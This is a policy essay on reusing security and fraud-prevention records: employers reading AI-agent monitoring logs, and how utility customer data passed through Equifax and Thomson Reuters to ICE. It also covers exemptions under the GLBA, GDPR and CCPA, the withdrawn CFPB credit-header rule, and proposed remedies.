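Few public cases, if any, clearly show an employer using logs from a security monitor for AI agents to judge staff. The closest examples involve simpler records of who uses AI. In August 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not signing up for AI coding tools after he told them to. In April that year, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company would add questions about AI use to performance reviews. Neither case shows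 that managers read what employees asked an agent to do.

There is slightly more evidence on model training. Meta tracked employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen activity to help train its AI models, then paused the programme in June 2026 after privacy complaints and a petition that more than 1,600 employees signed. This wasn't a reuse of security logs either, because Meta had collected the data for training. Anthropic uses the results of self-assessment to improve its other misuse classifiers, but that is close to the original purpose.

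The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. Companies have used agents widely for only a short time, and an employee who gets a poor review may never learn that a manager searched the logs. An employer also has legitimate reasons to keep the logs. If Priya's agent paid the wrong company €6,000, her employer would need to know whether she had asked for the payment, the agent had made a mistake or a website had tricked it. Searching the logs could clear Priya, but it could also show that she had been careless.

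### Limits on employers

In the EU and Britain, purpose limitation applies to workers' data too. An employer that collected agent logs to detect security problems would struggle to justify using them later to find slow workers. Asking for consent would rarely solve the problem, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. In guidance published in 2023, Britain's data protection regulator tells employers to inform workers about monitoring, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks before starting any monitoring likely to pose high ones.

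In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had fired an engineer after reading personal messages on an account he had opened to answer customers. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him beforehand how extensive the monitoring would be. So a general warning that "we monitor AI agents for security" might not give employees enough notice if managers also read the emails those agents open.

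The EU's AI Act treats systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Once the rules for these systems take effect, employers will have to tell workers before using such a system. An employer that converts an ordinary security monitor into a performance tool could also take on the much heavier legal duties of the system's maker, which gives companies a reason not to change a monitor's purpose casually.

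German law gives employees with an elected works council a say before any logs exist. Their employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology for monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so an agent monitor that logs each employee's requests would very likely need the council's agreement. The council could insist that managers have no access to the logs, or that two people approve each search.

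American rules are generally weaker. New York State, for example, requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, but a notice doesn't limit how the employer uses the results. Workplace rules also do little to protect Priya's client, who works for another company. In Europe, the client could use data protection law to object to Priya's employer keeping a copy of their email in its logs, but would first have to find out that an agent had read it.

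## Fraud-prevention records and the exemptions privacy law gives them

People who discover that a company holds their data can often make it delete the data or stop sharing it. Privacy laws usually make an exception for security and fraud prevention, with good reason, because fraudsters would otherwise have the records that identify them deleted. Suppose a man takes out five loans in other people's names and repays none of them. The lenders keep the phone number and address he used, and share them so that a sixth lender can recognise him.

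The fraud-prevention exemption matters less when somebody applies for a loan, because the lender can ask permission to check the applicant's identity and turn away anyone who refuses. It matters more for records of past applications and data from other companies. But a law that exempts fraud prevention in general covers all of these, along with anything else a company can plausibly describe as fraud prevention.

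### Three exemptions compared

The main American exemption for financial data is in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. Before a bank gives customers' private details to an unrelated company, it normally has to tell them and let them opt out. The U.S. Code's *Obligations with respect to disclosures of personal information* lets the bank skip both steps if it shares the details to prevent fraud.

| Law | What it exempts | Can the person refuse? | Does it limit reuse? |
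|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, recitals 47 and 49 | Processing "strictly necessary" to prevent fraud or protect networks counts as a legitimate interest | They can object, but the company may continue if it shows compelling grounds | Yes, purpose limitation still applies |
| GLBA | Sharing "to protect against or prevent actual or potential fraud" | No | Yes, recipients may use the data only for the exempt activity |
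| California Consumer Privacy Act | Keeping data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" for security | They can't force deletion of those data | Yes, but data covered by the GLBA fall outside the law |

The European wording is the narrowest, because a company has to show that it needs each use. The American wording covers "potential" fraud. Any customer could be a fraudster or a victim, so a bank can share details of people it has no reason to suspect. Neither customers nor other consumers have a right to opt out of this sharing, as the FTC explains in its guide for businesses.

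Under the GLBA, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1016.11 Limits on redisclosure and reuse of information* bars a company that receives data under an exception from using them for its own marketing. The company may use the data and pass them on only for the activity that the exception covers, or to answer a valid subpoena. But it may pass them on for that activity without limit, so a data broker can combine many banks' customer records into one fraud check and sell it to thousands of clients. The section also sets no deadline for deleting the records.

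### How an electricity customer's address reached ICE

Until October 2021, the details of an American household could travel like this:

1. A customer opens an electricity account and gives the company a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number.
2. The company passes them to the National Consumer Telecom & Utilities Exchange (NCTUE), a credit-data cooperative of energy, cable and phone companies. Members can use it to check who new applicants are and whether they left unpaid bills elsewhere.
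3. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, runs the exchange's database and sells the identifying details to data brokers.
4. Thomson Reuters, which also owns the Reuters news agency, adds them to CLEAR, a search product for investigators.
5. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, subscribes to CLEAR, and an agent looks up the address.

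The exchange's database covered more than 217 million customers, according to a letter to Equifax from the House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy (2021). ICE had reportedly paid $20.6 million for CLEAR between January 2017 and February 2021. Thomson Reuters promoted utility records as especially useful for finding "people who are not easily traceable through traditional sources". Few people can go without electricity, even if they avoid credit cards to escape attention.

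American Dragnet, a report by researchers at Georgetown Law, describes how an ICE agent used such records. In June 2020, the agent emailed a licensing official in Georgia because he was "at an impasse" in an immigration case. Utility records showed that the person he was looking for had recently left an address, and he hoped driver records would help him find them.

The exchange's contract with Equifax shows how incentive drift can begin with an apparent bargain. Equifax ran the service for free. In return, Senator Ron Wyden (2021) discovered, it could sell the identifying details of 171 million people and keep all the revenue. Major companies on the exchange's own board did not know their customers' data was being used this way until Wyden's office told their privacy lawyers. Equifax told him that Californians could opt out, but neither it nor the utilities had been open with customers about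 the sale.

### Why the law did not stop it

The industry calls the identifying details at the top of a credit report the credit header. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 allows credit bureaus to release a report only for certain purposes, such as a decision about a loan, insurance or a job. The bureaus have long argued that this restriction doesn't apply to the header on its own, because a name and address don't show whether somebody pays their debts. Courts have mostly agreed, according to the CFPB's analysis in the Federal Register (2024).

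The GLBA's protection for headers from banks depends on how the bank shared the data. If a bank supplied the headers to a credit bureau solely for credit reports, the bureau can't sell them to a people-search service. If the bank told its customers about the sharing and let them opt out, the bureau may be able to sell the same details. An outsider who sees an address in CLEAR can't tell how it got there. Power companies aren't normally financial institutions, so the Act probably didn't restrict what they gave the exchange.

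The GLBA also allows some disclosures to law enforcement. Wyden complained that neither the Act nor its regulations define when a government agency may obtain headers. An agency that would need a subpoena to demand a customer's address from a bank could instead buy it from a broker.

### What the companies stopped and what they still sell

In October 2021, the exchange told Equifax to stop selling its headers, after two of its members, Comcast and AT&T, took up the matter. The brokers kept selling what they had already bought. Dates of birth don't change, and if 8% of people move each year, about two-thirds of the addresses would still be correct five years later. NCLC's *Coalition Letter to CFPB* (2023), from a group of consumer advocates, reports that Thomson Reuters quickly said it would find the information elsewhere. The letter also points out that the exchange acted entirely under social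 pressure, so it could presumably start selling again if the pressure eased.

The credit bureaus continued to sell similar details they got from banks, according to *Wyden Urges CFPB to Protect Americans' Privacy*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. When the CFPB examined the market in late 2024, bureaus were still selling credit headers for purposes that the credit reporting law doesn't permit for full reports.

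LexisNexis, which sells identity checks to banks and search tools to police, replaced Thomson Reuters as ICE's main supplier of people searches in 2021. In August 2026, ICE planned to pay it millions more for data to feed into a platform built by the software company Palantir, according to procurement records described in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026). The data will help the part of ICE that carries out deportations, among others. Palantir has also built ICE ELITE, a system that combines private and government data to help the agency choose which neighbourhoods to target.

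Thomson Reuters has kept its own business with ICE. *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a subsidiary won a $125 million contract in September for a service that can monitor a million people. The contract runs for five years, according to *TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026). If ICE spends the full amount and monitors a million people, it will pay $25 per person per year. An investor valued Jumpshot at only a few dollars per user. The gap suggests that a government can be a much more lucrative customer than an advertiser, although ICE is paying for analysis as well as data.

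ICE's planning documents described the aim as "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior before crime and fraud can materialize". ICE asked for the contractor's own data, social media posts, location records and court records, among other things. Wilkinson's list of these sources doesn't mention credit headers or utility bills, though the contractor's own data could include them. It would be hard to distinguish this system from a bank's identity check under a privacy rule based only on whether the purpose was fraud prevention.

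Objections from employees and investors did not prevent the contract. BNN Bloomberg's *Thomson Reuters faces shareholder vote over ICE contracts* (2026) reported that shareholders were due to vote on the company's government work in June because some investors and employees feared that it helped the crackdown on undocumented immigrants. But the Thomson family's holding company owns about 70% of the shares, so outside investors could not win a vote without its support. In July, Ginsburg's *Thomson Reuters Is Profiting Off of ICE’S Reign of Terror* (2026) accused the company of trying to silence whistleblowers.

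### How much fraud do the records prevent?

Identity theft is common enough to justify a good deal of checking. Nearly 24 million Americans aged 16 or over experienced it in 2021, with losses of more than $16 billion, according to Justice Department figures that the CFPB cites. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimates that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion when American states rushed to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Some applied in other people's names, which identity checks are meant to catch.

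Trade associations say headers also help people comply with money-laundering law and find missing children, heirs and witnesses. Police use them to identify suspects and to rule people out. An accurate address can also keep officers from going to the wrong door.

The CFPB's summary of these arguments gives no estimate of how much fraud header checks prevent, but there are figures for some other systems. Cifas, a British organisation whose members share records of suspected fraud, says its members prevented more than £2 billion of losses in 2024. Such a figure depends on assumptions about how much each rejected applicant would have taken and whether another check would have caught them.

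A lender could measure the benefit of a header check more directly by running it on every applicant but ignoring the result for a small random group, who would get low credit limits to contain the losses. Suppose that 0.5% of applicants are impostors who would each take $3,000, and that the check catches 60% of them. The check would then save $9 per application, well above a fee of $1.

But all of that $9 comes from the lender's own query, whether or not anyone sells the same details to a people-search service, so it can't justify the later steps in the chain. A small broker might need the revenue from police and investigators to keep its database up to date. Equifax's deal suggests that the biggest brokers don't, since the resale revenue was valuable enough for Equifax to provide the utilities' credit service for free.

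Resale can also weaken the checks. If a bank identifies customers by their birth date and previous addresses, an impostor who can buy both will pass. Criminals have gained access to header data, in some cases by stealing the identities of former police officers, and sold searches for as little as $15, according to 404 Media reporting cited by the CFPB. Sellers on the freelance site Fiverr advertised people's Social Security numbers for $30. Other criminals used hacked broker accounts to support false claims for pandemic loans and unemployment benefits.

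Critics have a separate objection to government purchases, which doesn't depend on data leaking. The House subcommittee argued that subscribing to a private database appears to evade the Privacy Act, the federal law on the government's own records about people. ICE would have had to comply with that law if it had built the utility database itself. Thomson Reuters has said that its tools support investigations of serious crime and that it doesn't design them for deporting people who have committed none. When Wilkinson asked the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, what would prevent misuse of the new system, a spokesperson replied, "We will not comment on law enforcement sensitive methods."

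### The federal rule that the CFPB withdrew

In December 2024, the CFPB proposed to treat credit bureau headers as credit reports. Bureaus could then have sold them only to buyers with a purpose the law permits, which doesn't include general marketing or people searches. The proposal would also have applied the same law to many data brokers that sold information about people's income, credit history, credit scores or debt payments.

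The law firm Cooley objected that the CFPB's proposed rule would probably prevent many legitimate uses of credit headers, including work against fraud and identity theft (Cooley's *CFPB proposes new rule that if finalized would significantly expand FCRA’s reach* (2024)). The CFPB thought many of these predictions were overstated. A lender that checks a loan applicant already has a permitted purpose, and other companies could ask for the customer's written permission. Banks could still share details under the GLBA's fraud exception, as long as nobody had collected them for credit reports.

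Cooley's objection seems strongest for an online shop. A shop checking for a stolen card isn't deciding whether to lend money, so it would have had to ask the customer for permission or find another source of data. The burden would mostly have been inconvenience, because an honest customer has little reason to refuse a check that protects their own card.

The proposal would have restricted police and immigration agencies less than either side implied. Under existing law, a credit bureau may give any government agency a person's name, current and former addresses, and employers, without a permitted purpose. An agency could have obtained more with a subpoena or court order. The CFPB also asked for comments on exempting header sales to governments entirely. With that exemption, the rule would have stopped many marketers and people-search sites from buying headers but left ICE's access largely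 unchanged.

The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025. In *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2025), the agency said that the rule no longer matched the agency's policy aims or its interpretation of the law, which it was revising, and cited doubts about its legal authority. CDIA (2025), the trade association for credit bureaus, welcomed the withdrawal and noted that it had raised the same concerns. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, condemned the withdrawal and argued that data brokers themselves enable scams and fraud and endanger survivors of domestic violence.

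Some states have gone further since then, but their changes mostly don't reach the core of this trade. California's Delete Act lets residents ask every registered broker to delete their data, and brokers had to start processing these requests in August 2026. The Act exempts data covered by the GLBA or the credit reporting law, so a Californian who uses it may be removed from many marketing lists but remain in a header database. Connecticut narrowed its GLBA exemption in July 2026, so some companies that were exempt from its privacy law because the GLBA covered part of their business now have to follow it for the rest of their data.

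### What each remedy would change

Legislators and regulators have tried most of the proposed remedies somewhere, though rarely on this kind of record.

| Remedy | What it would change here | Where it has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reuse | A broker could not turn fraud-check data into a people search | The GLBA and GDPR; Twitter's $150 million settlement in 2022 for using security phone numbers in advertising |
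| Separate storage | Companies would find it harder to merge databases unnoticed | Germany's 2015 law on telecom records |
| Short retention | Old addresses would drop out of the database | Cifas, which keeps most fraud records for up to six years |
| Audits | Outsiders could learn who searched for whom, and why | A Treasury review of tax data shared with ICE |
| Deletion of derived models | A company would lose what it had built from misused data | FTC orders against Avast and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid |
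| Duty of loyalty | A company could not use customers' data against their interests | American bills, including one in 2022 that Congress did not pass |

Limits on reuse would help most, because they apply when a company turns a fraud check into a search product. The GLBA's limit would be stronger if it covered the same details however a company obtained them, and if it tied fraud prevention to a particular application or account. A bank could still check a new customer against other banks' records, but continuously monitoring a million people would no longer count as fraud prevention.

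Storing records separately makes it easier to detect a breach of the limits placed on them, but it can't make up for collecting too much. A German law required phone companies to keep customers' traffic records apart from their ordinary business systems. In 2022, the EU's top court still ruled against the law because it made companies store those records for almost everyone.

A short limit on how long lenders keep records would protect innocent applicants, but it would also help the man with five false loans. Six years is long enough to catch many repeat offenders, while a lender has little use for an innocent applicant's old address after a few months. A law could therefore set one period for records of suspected fraud and a shorter one for other records. This would help less with Social Security numbers, which are as useful to a thief after ten years as after one.

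Audits can find problems that the people in the database can't see. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that an agreement to share tax data with ICE did not meet requirements to protect the data's confidentiality and integrity, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*. But an auditor needs a standard to judge against, and an agency that buys data from a broker may have agreed to few rules for using it.

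In 2023, the FTC ordered Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, to delete the images and any models it had made from them. Deleting models would make little difference to CLEAR's address searches, which return records and don't depend on predictions. It could matter for the new ICE system if the contractor trains software on data about the people it monitors.

A duty of loyalty works best where the customer has a relationship with the company, as patients have with doctors. It would have required the power companies to find out how Equifax was paid before giving it their customers' details. The duty would be harder to apply to Thomson Reuters, because the customers never dealt with it.

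Most of these remedies restrict sellers. Wyden proposed restricting buyers by letting government agencies get headers only with a subpoena or court order. The House of Representatives passed a broader bill against government purchases, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in April 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2025, Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases, though its law focuses on sensitive electronic data, such as a person's location, and might not cover an address from an electricity bill.

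Requiring a court order would restrict ICE much more than requiring a subpoena. ICE can issue some subpoenas without a judge's approval, so requiring one would mainly create a record of each request. If a court order had been required, the agent in Georgia might still have obtained the utility records, but he would first have had to convince a judge that he had a good reason to look for that particular person.
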